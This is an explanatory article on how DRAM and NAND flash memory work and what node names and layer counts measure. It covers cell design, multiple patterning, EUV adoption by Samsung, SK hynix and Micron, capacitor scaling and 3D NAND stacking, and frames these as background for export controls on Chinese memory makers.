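# DRAM nodes, flash layer counts and export controls on memory chips

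## How DRAM and flash memory work, and what node names and layer counts measure

Computers keep data in two main kinds of memory chip. Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) is the fast working memory that a processor reads and writes while a program runs, and it loses its contents when the power goes off. NAND flash, used in solid-state drives, phones and memory cards, is slower and cheaper and keeps its data without power. Both kinds of chip consist mostly of billions of identical cells, and for decades makers improved both by shrinking the cells. Around 2013, flash makers began stacking cells in layers, while DRAM makers kept shrinking theirs in the plane of the chip. DRAM makers named their process generations, or nodes, 1x, 1y, 1z, 1α, 1β and 1γ. Flash makers describe their chips by the number of layers, such as 96, 128, 232 or more than 300. American export controls on Chinese memory makers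 have set limits in both nanometres and layers, so understanding the controls requires knowing what each number measures.

Few companies make DRAM or flash memory. The table lists those that *Memory Technology Trends & Outlook* (Choe, 2025) covers. Choe works for TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes commercial chips apart and measures them. Much of what outsiders know about the dimensions of memory chips comes from such teardowns.

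| Maker | Home country | Main memory products |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | South Korea | DRAM and flash |
| SK hynix (with its subsidiary Solidigm) | South Korea | DRAM and flash |
| Micron | United States | DRAM and flash |
| CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies) | China | DRAM |
| YMTC (Yangtze Memory Technologies) | China | Flash |
| Kioxia | Japan | Flash |
| SanDisk | United States | Flash |
| Nanya, Winbond, PSMC | Taiwan | DRAM |

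### The DRAM cell

A DRAM cell has one transistor and one capacitor. The capacitor stores a bit as electric charge, and the transistor is a switch between the capacitor and the wiring. The cells sit in a grid. A wordline runs along each row and turns on that row's transistors, while a bitline runs down each column and carries charge to and from the cells. The charge is tiny, about 40,000 electrons in a freshly written cell according to *The Memory Wall* (Patel, Koch and Tanj, 2024). The capacitor is roughly 1,000 nanometres (nm) tall and tens of nanometres wide.

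Reading such a cell is awkward because the bitline is itself a capacitor, and a much larger one. When the transistor opens, the charge spreads over both, and the voltage on the bitline moves by only a fraction of the original difference:

signal = (cell voltage − bitline voltage) ÷ (1 + bitline capacitance ÷ cell capacitance)

*Scaling DRAM Technology to Meet Future Demands* (Woo, Elsasser and colleagues, 2026) puts the divisor at 5 to 10. DDR5, the current standard for computer memory, runs at 1.1 volts. If the bitline rests at half of that, the signal is between 55 and 110 millivolts. The sense amplifier, a circuit at the end of the bitline, uses this signal to detect whether the cell held a 1 or a 0, but manufacturing variation gives the amplifier an error of a few tens of millivolts.

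Reading a cell drains it, so the sense amplifier drives the bitline back to full voltage, which rewrites the bit. Refresh is the same operation on a timer. Charge leaks out of the capacitor even when the transistor is off, so the chip must read and rewrite every row before the signal becomes too weak, as often as every 32 milliseconds according to Patel and colleagues.

Leakage and weak signals also make the cell hard to shrink. A narrower cell has room only for a smaller capacitor, which gives the amplifier a weaker signal and loses its charge sooner. Choe reports in *DRAM Scaling Trend and Beyond* that capacitance had fallen below 10 femtofarads per cell by the 1z and 1a nodes, and that makers want to keep it above 6 or 7.

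### Half-pitch and the 6F² cell

In a pattern of parallel lines separated by gaps of the same width, the pitch is the distance between the centres of two neighbouring lines, or one line plus one gap. Half the pitch is the width of a single line, which engineers call F, the minimum feature size. When two such patterns cross at right angles, there is one crossing in every square of 2F by 2F. A flat grid with one memory cell at each crossing therefore needs an area of at least 4F² per cell.

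Standard DRAM does not reach that minimum, because it leaves some sites empty. Short strips of active silicon, the material in which the transistors sit, run under the wordlines. Each strip holds two transistors that share one bitline contact. A gap between strips keeps neighbouring pairs from connecting, but it takes up a site where a third transistor could have gone. Two sites in three therefore hold a cell, which Chipworks' *Samsung's 3x DDR3 SDRAM* (2011) treats as the better definition of the layout. The area per cell is then 4F² × 3/2 = 6F², or a rectangle of 2F by 3F. DRAM makers adopted this layout from 2007, replacing an older 8F² layout.

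"6F²" describes the pattern of a DRAM cell layout well, but it is a poor way to calculate the cell's area. For Samsung's 1x node, where F = 18 nm, the formula gives 6 × 18² = 1,944 nm². TechInsights (2017) measured a wordline pitch of 48 nm and a bitline pitch of 54 nm on this chip, so each cell takes up 48 × 54 = 2,592 nm², a third more than the formula gives. The bitline pitch is exactly 3F, as in the ideal layout, but the wordline pitch is about 2.7F instead of 2F. The likely reason, according to SemiWiki's *Application-Specific Lithography*, is that a true 6F² layout leaves too little distance between the transistor gates. The discrepancy remains at Samsung's 1b node, for which Choe gives an F of 12.5 nm, implying 938 nm², and a measured cell area of 1,230 nm².

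Dividing the cell area by six and taking the square root is also an unreliable way to find F. The Samsung chip that Chipworks opened in 2011 had wordlines and bitlines at a 96 nm pitch, so the usual method of halving that pitch makes it a 48 nm chip. Its active strips were 64 nm apart along the wordline, and halving that distance makes it a 32 nm chip. Calculating from the cell area gives 39 nm, which doesn't match any length in the layout. The meaning of any commercial or legal limit in nanometres therefore depends on which method its author had in mind.

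### Node names

Below 20 nm, DRAM makers stopped quoting a number and called successive generations 1x, 1y and 1z. These are marketing labels that correspond only loosely to physical dimensions. All About Circuits gives nominal ranges of 19 to 17 nm for 1x, 16 to 14 nm for 1y and 13 to 11 nm for 1z, but teardowns found about 16 nm for 1z.

After 1z, Samsung and SK hynix named their nodes 1a, 1b and 1c, and Micron named the same steps 1α, 1β and 1γ. Choe pairs these names one to one. The generation numbers agree, since Micron's *1 gamma technology brief* calls 1γ the sixth generation and Tsai (2026), in *Samsung advances 1d DRAM roadmap; pilot production eyed by end-2027*, calls Samsung's 1d the seventh. The generation after 1d, the first below 10 nm, is called 10a at Samsung and 0a at TechInsights.

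Most half-pitches in the table below are TechInsights measurements. The 1y and 1z half-pitches come from a TechInsights text that SemiWiki reprinted, and Micron's 1α figure comes from Semiconductor Engineering's *Micron D1α, The Most Advanced Node Yet On DRAM*. The upper value for the fourth generation is one third of the bitline pitch in TechInsights' *SK hynix H5CGD8MHBD-X021 D1a EUV 24Gb DDR5 DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis*. Cell areas for 1y and 1z are from TechInsights' *Industry-leading DDR5 Technology*. The table has only a forecast for the sixth generation, from *Memory technology* (2023).

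| Generation | Samsung, SK hynix | Micron | Approximate F (nm) | Cell area (nm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1x | 1x | 18 | 2,590 |
| 2 | 1y | 1y | 17 | 2,200–2,300 |
| 3 | 1z | 1z | 15.8–16.2 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 1a | 1α | 14.4–14.8 | 1,670–1,760 |
| 5 | 1b | 1β | 12.5–13.1 | 1,230–1,330 |
| 6 | 1c | 1γ | about 11 (forecast) | – |

Chips of the same generation can differ considerably in bit density, the usual measure for comparing them, which is a chip's capacity in gigabits (Gb) divided by its area. At 1z, all three leading makers had cells of about the same size, yet Semiconductor Engineering lists 0.299 Gb/mm² for a Samsung chip, 0.296 for one from SK hynix and 0.247 for one from Micron. Woo and colleagues put the cells' share of the chip's area at about half. Amplifiers, decoders and interface circuits take up the rest, so a designer can increase density by packing those circuits better,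 without changing the cell.

### The flash cell and the layer count

A flash cell is a single transistor with no capacitor. An extra layer, insulated on all sides, sits between the transistor's gate and its channel. A high voltage on the gate pulls electrons through the insulation into this layer, where they stay for years. Trapped electrons make the transistor harder to switch on, so the chip reads the cell by finding the gate voltage at which current starts to flow. Because the amount of trapped charge is adjustable, one cell can store several bits. Storing n bits requires 2ⁿ distinguishable levels, so a three-bit cell (TLC, for triple-level cell) needs eight and a four-bit cell (QLC) needs sixteen. Each added bit narrows the gaps between levels.

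NAND flash connects its cells in series to form strings. To read one cell, the chip switches all the other cells in the string fully on and checks whether current passes. Reading this way is slow, but the series layout saves space because each cell doesn't need its own contact. The strings lay flat on the silicon in older flash, but they stand upright in current chips. Horizontal sheets of conductor act as the gates, a vertical channel runs down through all of them, and each place where the channel passes through a sheet can serve as a cell.

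The layer count includes only some of those sheets. Select gates at the ends of the string connect it to the rest of the chip. Makers also add dummy layers, which store nothing, to ease problems that come with tall stacks. Choe (2019) counted the gates in three generations of flash from Micron and Intel. The 32-layer chip had 40 gates, 32 of them active. The 64-layer chip had 76, with 66 active, and the 96-layer chip had 108, with 98 active, so the advertised number in both was two below the active count. Micron's later 176-layer chip has 195 gates, according to TechInsights.

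Careless use of these figures can make one product look like several. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker ships record-breakers* reported that a YMTC chip had 294 gates in total and 232 active layers. Choe lists a YMTC chip with 267 layers, which is quite possibly the same one.

Even a count of only the active layers does not determine how much a chip stores. *Comparison* (Tan, 2023) covers chips from four makers, all with three bits per cell. The table below lists the seven with a capacity of 512 Gb. A deck, in the last column, is a block of layers that the maker etches together.

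| Active layers | Maker | Bit density (Gb/mm²) | Height per layer (nm) | Decks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | Samsung | 6.96 | 44 | 1 |
| 128 | Micron | 7.75 | 56 | 2 |
| 128 | SK hynix | 8.13 | 52 | 2 |
| 128 | YMTC | 8.47 | 58 | 2 |
| 176 | Micron | 10.27 | 56 | 2 |
| 176 | Samsung | 10.87 | 43 | 2 |
| 176 | SK hynix | 11.01 | 45 | 2 |

At 128 layers, YMTC's chip stored 22% more per square millimetre than Samsung's, although Samsung had the thinnest layers and YMTC the thickest. Thinner layers make a stack shorter and easier to etch, but they save no area. Samsung's chip was less dense mainly because its control circuitry sat beside the cells. The other three makers had already put theirs above or below the cells, which Samsung did only at 176 layers. With that change, its density rose by 56% on 38% more layers. Density also depends on the spacing of the vertical channels and the number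 of bits per cell. A four-bit chip stores a third more than a three-bit chip with the same number of cells.

### Why the two roadmaps have no common yardstick

DRAM has always had a single layer of cells, and it gets denser as F falls. Between Samsung's 1x and 1b nodes, F went from 18 to 12.5 nm and the area of a cell roughly halved. In flash, the horizontal dimensions have hardly changed. In Tan's comparison, YMTC's 128-layer and 232-layer chips have the same bitline pitch, 39 nm, but bit density rose from 8.47 to 15.03 Gb/mm², almost in proportion to the number of layers. Measuring those chips in nanometres would therefore miss the improvement.

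Bit density can be measured for both DRAM and flash, but it is a poor measure of how advanced the manufacturing is. YMTC's 232-layer flash chip stores over thirty times as much per square millimetre as Samsung's 1b DRAM. Divided by the number of layers, its density is only about 0.065 Gb/mm², about 15% of the DRAM figure, even with three bits in every cell. DRAM makers have to print very fine patterns and build a tall capacitor on each cell. Flash makers can use coarser patterns but have to etch straight, narrow holes through the whole stack of layers, which in YMTC's chip is more than 12 micrometres high. An advance in one technology has no fixed equivalent in the other, and a country can be close to the front in one and years behind in the other.

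The division may not last, because DRAM makers are working on cells that lie on their side, capacitor included, so that they can also be stacked in layers. TechInsights' *Memory Technology Roadmaps* (2026) follows several such designs. None of the nodes in the table above uses one.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the memory beside most AI processors, is a stack of finished DRAM chips, typically eight or more, joined by vertical metal connections called through-silicon vias (TSVs). The stack's height is the number of chips and isn't comparable to a flash layer count, because each chip has only one layer of cells, made on an ordinary DRAM node.

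### Wafers, yield and stages of production

Makers build memory on round silicon wafers 300 mm across, then cut each wafer into rectangular chips, or dies. By area alone, a wafer has room for about 1,900 of Samsung's 1b dies, at 36.7 mm² each, though the round edge wastes some of it. Yield is the share of dies that work. TweakTown's *SK hynix has 'phenomenal' yield rate increase of its 1c DRAM modules* reported a rise from 60% to over 80% at SK hynix. The figure is unconfirmed, but such a rise would produce a third more working chips from the same wafers and machines. The usual measure of a plant's capacity, wafer starts per month, counts the wafers going in, but the number of bits that come out also depends on density and yield.

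A new node takes years to get from a first working chip to the market. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Produces Sub-10nm 10a DRAM Working Die Using 4F Square, VCT* (2026) gives a typical sequence for Samsung's 10a: a working die in March 2026, the end of development later that year, quality tests in 2027 and a move to mass-production lines in 2028. Before full output, a maker sends customers samples to try in their own systems. Risk production is a small trial run on the production line before the process or the customer's approval is final. It is called that because the maker bears the loss if the chips can't be sold. Volume production is steady output for paying customers.

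Company announcements often don't distinguish between these stages. In its brief on 1γ, for instance, Micron announces "mass production readiness" and the start of shipments in the same sentence, and neither phrase indicates how many chips the company was making.

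## DRAM from 1x to 1β, 2016 to 2022

Samsung put the first 1x chip, an 8 Gb DDR4 die, into mass production in April 2016. By November 2022, when Micron was shipping samples of 1β, the leading makers had gone through five generations and roughly halved the area of the cell. The table lists their announcements alongside teardown findings. The last column gives each maker's own estimate of how many more chips or bits it gets from a wafer than it did with its previous node. Density depends on the type of chip as well as the node, so comparisons are fairest within one type. DDR chips go into computers, and LPDDR chips are a low-power version for phones.

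| Node | Maker | Mass production, announced or planned | Cell area (nm²) | Bit density (Gb/mm²) | Claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | Samsung | April 2016 | 2,590 | 0.189 (LPDDR4X) | 30% |
| 1x | Micron | 2017–2018 | – | 0.167 (DDR4) | – |
| 1x | SK hynix | 2017–2018 | – | 0.191 (LPDDR4) | – |
| 1y | Samsung | late 2017 | 2,300 | 0.237 (LPDDR4X) | 30% |
| 1y | Micron | 2018 | 2,400 | 0.205 (DDR4) | – |
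| 1y | SK hynix | second half of 2019 | 2,200 | 0.213 (DDR5) | 20% |
| 1z | Samsung | second half of 2019 | 1,970 | 0.299 (DDR4) | over 20% |
| 1z | Micron | August 2019 | 2,040 | 0.247 (DDR4) | – |
| 1z | SK hynix | 2020 | about 2,000 | 0.296 (DDR4) | 27% |
| 1α | Micron | January 2021 | 1,672 | 0.315 (DDR4) | 40% |
| 1a | SK hynix | July 2021 | – | 0.304 (DDR5) | 25% |
| 1a | Samsung | October 2021 | – | – | 20% |
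| 1β | Micron | samples, November 2022 | 1,330 | 0.435 (LPDDR5) | 35% |
| 1b | Samsung | – | 1,230 | 0.436 (LPDDR5X) | – |
| 1b | SK hynix | – | 1,250 | 0.421 (DDR5) | – |

The 1x entries are based on Samsung (2016), with the other two makers' dates taken from TechInsights (2019). The 1y entries are based on DigiTimes, AnandTech's *SK Hynix to Start Using 2nd Gen 10nm-class DRAM Process Technology* and btarunr's *SK Hynix Develops 10 nm-class 8 Gb DDR4 DRAM*. Samsung, Micron (2019) and SK hynix (2019) each announced its own 1z node, and Micron (2021) announced 1α. Most of the 1x and 1y measurements come from Choe's 2019 survey, and the 1b measurements come from Choe's 2025 comparison.

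Samsung started with a clear lead. Micron's 1x cell was no smaller than the cell in Samsung's older 2y generation, and SK hynix reached 1y more than 18 months after Samsung. Samsung's lead had almost disappeared by 1z, and Micron then announced 1α six months before SK hynix and nine months before Samsung.

Teardowns only partly support the claimed gains. Samsung's 12 Gb phone chip shrank from 53.53 mm² at 1y to 43.98 mm² at 1z, according to Signal Integrity Journal, allowing 22% more chips per wafer, in line with Samsung's claim. Micron's claim of 40% for 1α looks high against the 28% that Semiconductor Engineering reports between two Micron DDR4 dies. SK hynix's claims for 1z and 1a compound to 59%, but its 16 Gb DDR5 die shrank from 75.21 mm² at 1y to 52.61 mm² at 1a, a gain of 43%. TechInsights' *SK Hynix D1a EUV 16 Gb DDR5 DRAM Transistor Characteristics* gives the 1a die size. Makers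 choose which two products to compare, and Micron's 1α figure assumed mature yields.

### Why one exposure cannot print the cells

A lithography machine, or scanner, projects the image of a mask onto a light-sensitive coating, the resist, on the wafer. The smallest half-pitch it can print is:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture depends on the width of the cone of light that the lens focuses on the wafer. The factor k1 covers everything else, including the illumination angle, mask design and resist quality. Engineers have spent decades lowering k1, but for evenly spaced lines in a single exposure it cannot fall below 0.25, because the lens would no longer capture the two beams that must interfere to form the lines.

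The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use 193 nm light from an argon fluoride laser. In air, the numerical aperture cannot exceed 1. Immersion scanners raise it to 1.35 by putting water between the lens and the wafer. The half-pitch limit is then 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 = 35.7 nm, or a pitch of about 71 nm. In practice, Micron gets just below 40 nm with immersion.

Samsung's 1x chip was already far beyond that. Its finest pattern was the array of active silicon strips, which TechInsights measured at a pitch of 36 nm. Printing an 18 nm half-pitch in one exposure would take a k1 of 0.126, half the physical minimum, and no improvement in masks or resists can close that gap. Samsung's 1b, with an active pitch of 23.5 nm, would need a k1 of 0.08.

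Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. All About Industries' *SK Hynix Installs ASML's High-NA EUV Scanner As the First Memory Manufacturer* gives their standard numerical aperture as 0.33. The same calculation then gives a limit of 10.2 nm, so one EUV exposure could in theory print Samsung's 1b lines, with little margin.

### Double and quadruple patterning

DRAM makers got past the DUV limit by moving the difficult work from the scanner to deposition and etching tools, which can control film thickness to a fraction of a nanometre. Flash makers did this first. Micron says it developed the first flash memory with double patterning in 2007, and Toshiba and Samsung later used quadruple patterning for flash at 15 and 14 nm.

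The active strips in Micron's 1β chip have a pitch of 24 nm. Four times that is 96 nm, which an immersion scanner prints comfortably. With idealised widths, the process runs as follows:

1. The scanner prints lines of resist at a pitch of 96 nm. A short etch trims them to a width of 36 nm, with gaps of 60 nm.
2. A plasma etch copies the lines into a sacrificial layer underneath. Engineers call these temporary lines mandrels.
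3. A deposition tool coats the whole surface with a film 12 nm thick, building it up about one atomic layer at a time so that tops, sides and floors get the same thickness.
4. A second etch, aimed straight down, removes 12 nm of film. This clears the tops of the mandrels and the floors between them, but the film on the sides is as tall as the mandrel and survives. These remaining walls are the spacers.
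5. A chemical that attacks only the mandrels removes them. Each mandrel leaves two spacers, 12 nm wide, and the pitch is now 48 nm.

This is called self-aligned double patterning because the edges of the mandrel fix the position of the spacers, with no second exposure. For quadruple patterning, the maker etches the spacer pattern into another sacrificial layer and repeats steps 3 to 5. The new spacers are 12 nm wide and 12 nm apart, a pitch of 24 nm, still with only one exposure.

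An error in the mandrel's width carries through the later steps and makes the final gaps uneven, an effect engineers call pitch walking. If the trimmed mandrel is 38 nm wide instead of 36, the first spacers are alternately 50 and 46 nm apart, and the final gaps run 12, 14, 12, 10 nm. The 2 nm error makes the widest gaps 40% wider than the narrowest, and later layers have to be aligned to lines that are slightly out of place.

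Double patterning halves the immersion limit to a pitch of about 36 to 40 nm, and quadruple patterning quarters it to 18 to 20 nm. Samsung's 1x needed quadruple patterning only for its active strips, since double patterning was enough for wordlines at 48 nm and bitlines at 54 nm. By 1b, all three makers' wordlines, at 33 to 34 nm, were also too fine for double patterning, and their bitlines, at 38 to 39 nm, were near its limit.

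Another weakness of spacers is that they form only parallel lines, joined in loops at the ends. An extra mask has to cut the loops open, and at the active layer a denser set of cuts divides each line into short strips. SemiWiki examined an active layer with a 28 nm pitch and judged the cuts harder to make than the lines.

Contacts and wiring that don't run in regular lines are harder still. The maker may have to split such a pattern over several masks, then expose and etch each in turn. Every exposure has its own alignment error, called overlay, and errors between masks can cause shorts or breaks. Spacers can do some of this patterning instead. In *Self-Aligned Spacer Patterning for Minimum Pitch Metal in DRAM*, chentfred describes a scheme that would extend DUV to metal wiring with a pitch of about 37 nm.

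### The capacitor

Printing smaller cells leaves less room for the capacitor, which still has to hold enough charge for the sense amplifier. Its capacitance is:

C = kε₀A ÷ d

A is the area of the facing electrodes, d is the thickness of the insulator between them, ε₀ is a physical constant, and k is the insulator's dielectric constant, the factor by which it raises the capacitance compared with a vacuum.

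For Samsung's 1x chip, TechInsights derived a capacitance of 7.4 femtofarads and an equivalent oxide thickness of 1.06 nm. Equivalent oxide thickness is the thickness of silicon dioxide, which has a k of 3.9, that would give the same capacitance over the same area. The actual film can be much thicker because its k is higher. For example, 6.8 nm of a material with a k of 25 is equivalent to 1.06 nm of silicon dioxide. With these values, the capacitance formula gives a plate area of about 227,000 nm², almost 90 times the area of the whole cell.

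Only a tall structure has that much surface. A hollow metal cylinder with an outer diameter of 35 nm and an inner diameter of 25 nm, coated with insulator on both sides, would have to be about 1,200 nm high.

Shrinking the cell to 1,230 nm², as in Samsung's 1b, reduces all widths by 31%, so the cylinder is 24 nm across outside and 17 nm inside. Two layers of insulator, each 6 nm thick, leave only 5 nm inside for the second electrode. The maker can instead build a solid pillar, which uses only the outer surface, but it must be about 3,000 nm tall, or 125 times its width, to keep the same capacitance with the same insulator. Accepting 6 femtofarads reduces the height to about 2,400 nm. Halving the equivalent oxide thickness instead keeps the original 7.4 femtofarads at a height of about 1,500 nm.

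The makers used all of these remedies. At 1x, SK hynix filled its cylinders with silicon and used only the outer surface, in effect making them pillars. Samsung moved to an intermediate shape at 1z. All the makers let capacitance fall. The insulators also became more complex. Samsung's 1x insulator had two layers based on zirconium oxide, while Choe found five layers containing zirconium, hafnium and aluminium in SK hynix's 1b chip.

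Better insulators are difficult to find because materials with a high k tend to leak more. Aluminium oxide is one of the layers that reduce leakage, but it lowers the k of the whole stack. Choe expects that much smaller cells will need a k above 50 to keep a capacitance of 7 femtofarads. One candidate is strontium titanate with ruthenium electrodes, which might reduce the equivalent thickness to below 0.5 nm.

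Taller capacitors need deeper holes, which are harder to etch. The maker deposits a thick sacrificial mould and etches a hole through it for each of the billions of capacitors on a chip. As a hole deepens, fewer ions reach the bottom and reaction products escape more slowly, so the hole can taper, bow or twist into its neighbour. The maker lines or fills the holes with metal and dissolves the mould, leaving thin columns that would topple without a supporting mesh. It then has to coat every column with an even layer of insulator from top to bottom. On Samsung's 20 nm chips, the insulator was thicker at the top than at the bottom. For 1x, Samsung says it reduced the variation to a few tenths of a nanometre.

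### The transistor and the surrounding circuits

The cell transistor posed a similar problem. If the source and drain of a flat transistor are too close together, current leaks between them even when the transistor is off, and the capacitor loses its charge. The buried wordline avoids this by putting the gate in a trench in the silicon. Current travels down one side of the trench and up the other, so the channel is much longer than the surface distance between source and drain. All three makers used buried wordlines throughout this period.

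Older chips have a tungsten gate lined with titanium nitride inside the trench, while the gates in all three 1b chips are titanium nitride with polysilicon. Polysilicon in the upper part of the gate weakens the electric field next to the capacitor's contact, which reduces another source of leakage.

Makers also protected the signal by lowering the capacitance of the bitline. If the bitline's capacitance falls in proportion to the cell's, the sense amplifier receives the same voltage. At 1y, Samsung surrounded its bitlines with narrow air gaps, because air has the lowest dielectric constant of any practical insulator. It also added more sensitive detection circuits.

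Outside the cell array, DRAM makers adopted high-k metal gates, which logic chips had used for years. A conventional transistor has a thin film of silicon oxide under a polysilicon gate. Thinning the oxide makes the transistor faster but lets current leak through. A high-k film gives the gate the same control at a greater thickness, and a metal gate avoids a loss of control that occurs in polysilicon. Samsung used high-k metal gates in graphics memory in 2018, the first such use in DRAM according to TechInsights, and later in DDR5. Micron's 1β used second-generation high-k metal gates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron Unveils 1β (1-beta) DRAM Process Node, LPDDR5X-8500 Memory*. These gates let chips run faster at lower voltage but don't shrink the memory cell.

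### Three decisions on EUV

Samsung was the first to try EUV in DRAM. In March 2020 it announced that it had shipped a million modules with 1x chips made partly with EUV. It expected EUV to reduce repeated patterning steps, make patterns more accurate, improve yield and shorten development, and it planned to use it fully from 1a.

At 1z, Samsung sold phone memory made with and without EUV, so the two processes could be compared. TechInsights found that both versions had a cell area of 1,970 nm². The EUV version had a density of 0.273 Gb/mm², compared with 0.261 for the other, but the dies had different capacities (12 and 16 Gb), so the cause of the difference is unclear. Samsung used EUV for only one mask, which formed the landing pads under the capacitors and some wiring in the sense amplifiers. The pads had a pitch of about 40 nm, much coarser than that of the active strips. The visible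 benefit of EUV was smoother wiring edges, which probably meant fewer shorts and breaks.

Micron made its 1α DRAM using only argon fluoride light, and the cell measured 14.4 nm. Micron had been shipping the chip for almost a year when Samsung raised the number of EUV layers to five for its own 1a node and described 14 nm as "not possible with the conventional argon fluoride (ArF) process".

SK hynix changed its position on EUV between 2019 and 2021. It advertised its 1z node as cheaper because the node did not use "highly expensive" EUV. For 1a it adopted EUV in volume, after what Semiconductor Digest describes as partial use at 1y. According to *SK Hynix joins Micron in 4th-gen 10nm DRAM production* (Lee, 2021), the company committed 4.75 trillion won to EUV equipment up to 2025 and expected EUV to reduce the number of manufacturing stages. The Korea Times (2021) reported the company's estimate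 of 25% more chips per wafer. In the 1a chip that TechInsights opened, SK hynix had used EUV for the capacitor landing pads and the first metal layer. These layers match the two main uses of EUV given in a 2021 presentation from EUV Litho, which are metal routing and dense pillars or contacts.

EUV entered DRAM mainly through the irregular layers, where it replaces several DUV masks. The finest lines are regular, so spacers suit them well. SemiWiki preferred quadruple patterning to EUV for a 28 nm active layer.

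Micron made its DRAM without EUV through 1β. In 2021 its executives told Tom's Hardware that EUV scanners were expensive, slower than DUV scanners and less consistent in the widths they printed, so any saving in process steps would bring little benefit. Micron expected EUV to become competitive within about three years and planned to do without it through 1γ. It instead introduced EUV at 1γ, one node earlier than planned, as TechInsights' *Micron D1γ 16 Gb DDR5 DRAM* confirms.

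At the fourth generation, Micron, which did not use EUV, claimed the largest gain, 40%, compared with 25% at SK hynix and 20% at Samsung. This was partly because Micron had the least dense 1z chip and so the most room to improve. About ten percentage points of its gain came from a more efficient layout. Still, the comparison makes it hard to argue that EUV determined density at this stage.

### What DUV alone can reach, and at what price

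Micron's 1β is the best evidence on this question, because both of its rivals had already adopted EUV. Without EUV, Micron matched Samsung's density. Dividing 16 Gb by the area of each die gives 0.436 Gb/mm² for Samsung, 0.435 for Micron and 0.421 for SK hynix. Choe's comparison shows a wider gap between Samsung and Micron, at 446.67 against 435.0 megabits per square millimetre, because Choe counts 1,024 megabits to the gigabit for Samsung and SK hynix but 1,000 for Micron.

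However, Micron's cell was 8% larger than Samsung's. Cell area multiplied by the number of bits comes to about 62% of Micron's die and 58% of Samsung's, so Micron made up for its larger cell by packing the remaining circuits more tightly. It also used seven metal layers to Samsung's six, which may have helped. With Samsung's smaller cell and no other change, Micron's die would have been about 5% smaller. That is a rough upper estimate of how much the lack of EUV enlarged Micron's die, since the two companies' cells also differ for other reasons.

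Patterning with DUV takes more steps than with EUV, though how much they add to the cost is harder to say. Quadruple patterning needs two rounds of coating, etching and mandrel removal, followed by cuts, where a single EUV exposure would need one etch. The irregular layers need extra DUV masks, each with its own exposure. The added steps take up machines and floor space, so a plant of a given size starts fewer wafers, and each wafer takes longer to finish.

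Extra steps also lower yield. If each step ruined 0.1% of the dies, 40 steps would ruin about 4% of them, and at 1% per step the loss would be about a third. How much yield a maker loses by avoiding EUV therefore depends heavily on how good it is at etching, deposition and alignment. Micron had decades of practice and could buy the best DUV scanners and etching tools, so its results show what is possible under favourable conditions. CXMT's most advanced chip in Choe's comparison has an active pitch of 29.8 nm, which is well within the range that Micron covered with DUV.

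Quadruple patterning reaches its limit at a pitch of 18 to 20 nm, and the 1b chips were at 23.4 to 24 nm. If the next generation has a half-pitch of about 11 nm, as forecast, and the same proportions, its active strips will need a pitch of about 21 nm. DUV can just about print that, with less tolerance for pitch walking and misplaced cuts. Micron moved to EUV at 1γ, where it claims over 30% more bits per wafer than at 1β. The move suggests that the extra patterning steps had become more expensive than EUV scanners while DUV could still print the lines.

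## Flash memory from 24 to 232 layers, 2013 to 2022

Samsung (2013) announced mass production of the first flash chip with stacked cells, which had 24 layers, in August 2013. By the end of 2022, Micron was shipping 232-layer chips and Samsung was making 236-layer chips. The cells in these chips are much larger than those in the last flat chips. Adding layers required machines that could deposit hundreds of even films and etch deep, narrow holes through them, but not finer lithography.

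### Why flat flash stopped shrinking

The features of planar flash memory shrank almost every year for more than a decade. Samsung's went from 120 nm in 2003 to 16 nm in 2014, according to *3D NAND* (Jones, 2016). At 16 nm, the finest layers needed quadruple patterning, and patterning grew to nearly two thirds of the cost of processing a wafer.

The cells also began to disturb each other. Flat flash stored its electrons in a piece of conducting polysilicon called a floating gate. Charge on one floating gate slightly changes the voltage at which neighbouring cells switch on, and the effect grows as the cells get closer. Smaller cells also hold fewer electrons, so losing one matters more. At Micron and SK hynix, cell dimensions had been shrinking by about 23% a year, but eeNews Europe's *TechInsights* shows that this slowed dramatically below 25 nm. imec, a Belgian research institute, puts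 the end of flat scaling at a half-pitch of about 15 nm.

Stacking let makers enlarge the cells again. *Improving 3D NAND Flash Memory Lifetime by Tolerating Early Retention Loss* (2018) tested stacked chips with features of 30 to 50 nm. Interference from an adjacent cell was at most 2.7%, compared with 4.5% in flat flash at 20 to 24 nm. The study attributed the improvement mainly to the larger features.

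Stacked flash cells were larger than flat ones, so the first layers brought no gain in density. In Micron's 128-layer and 176-layer chips, a cell seen from above takes up 0.020 square micrometres (µm²), according to TechInsights' *Micron B47R 3D CTF CuA NAND Die, the World's First 176L (195T)!*. A flat cell of 4F² at 16 nm takes up 4 × 16² = 1,024 nm², or about 0.001 µm². By cell area alone, a stacked chip would therefore need about 20 layers to match flat flash, and Samsung's first had 24.

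To make vertical strings of cells, manufacturers deposit many layers and then etch holes through all of them together, so one patterning step defines the cells in every layer. Stacking complete layers of flat cells would have required separate patterning for each layer, and the cost would have risen with every one.

### How makers build a stack

The maker first covers the wafer with alternating films of silicon oxide and silicon nitride. *NAND Flash Monopoly Broken?* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) gives the thickness of each film as 20 to 30 nm. The oxide will insulate the gates from each other, while the nitride fills the space for the gates until metal replaces it. Each pair of films becomes one layer of the finished chip, and the thickness of the pair is called the layer pitch. Micron's 176-layer chip has 195 gates, so it needs almost 400 films.

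The maker puts a thick carbon mask on top of the films and copies a pattern of round openings about 100 nm wide into it. A plasma etcher then drives ions straight down through the openings to make the channel holes. Micron's 176-layer chip holds 512 Gb at three bits per cell, so it needs roughly a billion holes (512 billion ÷ 3 ÷ 176), and a whole wafer has more than a trillion.

Several films then line the wall of each hole. From the outside in, these are an oxide that blocks charge from reaching the gate, a nitride that traps electrons, a thin oxide that electrons can tunnel through, and the polysilicon channel that carries the current. The channel is a hollow tube, which engineers compare to macaroni. The hole must be wide enough to fit all of these films.

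Charge-trap cells store electrons in nitride, an insulator. The electrons stay roughly where they enter it, so one continuous film can serve every cell in the hole. A floating gate conducts, so the maker has to cut a recess into the wall at each layer, fill it with polysilicon and isolate that polysilicon from the layers above and below. This isolation prevents charge from spreading between cells, which can happen along a continuous nitride film. However, *Architecture and Process Integration Overview of 3D NAND Flash Technologies* (2021) finds floating gates less suited to tall stacks because their thicker films limit how narrow the hole can be.

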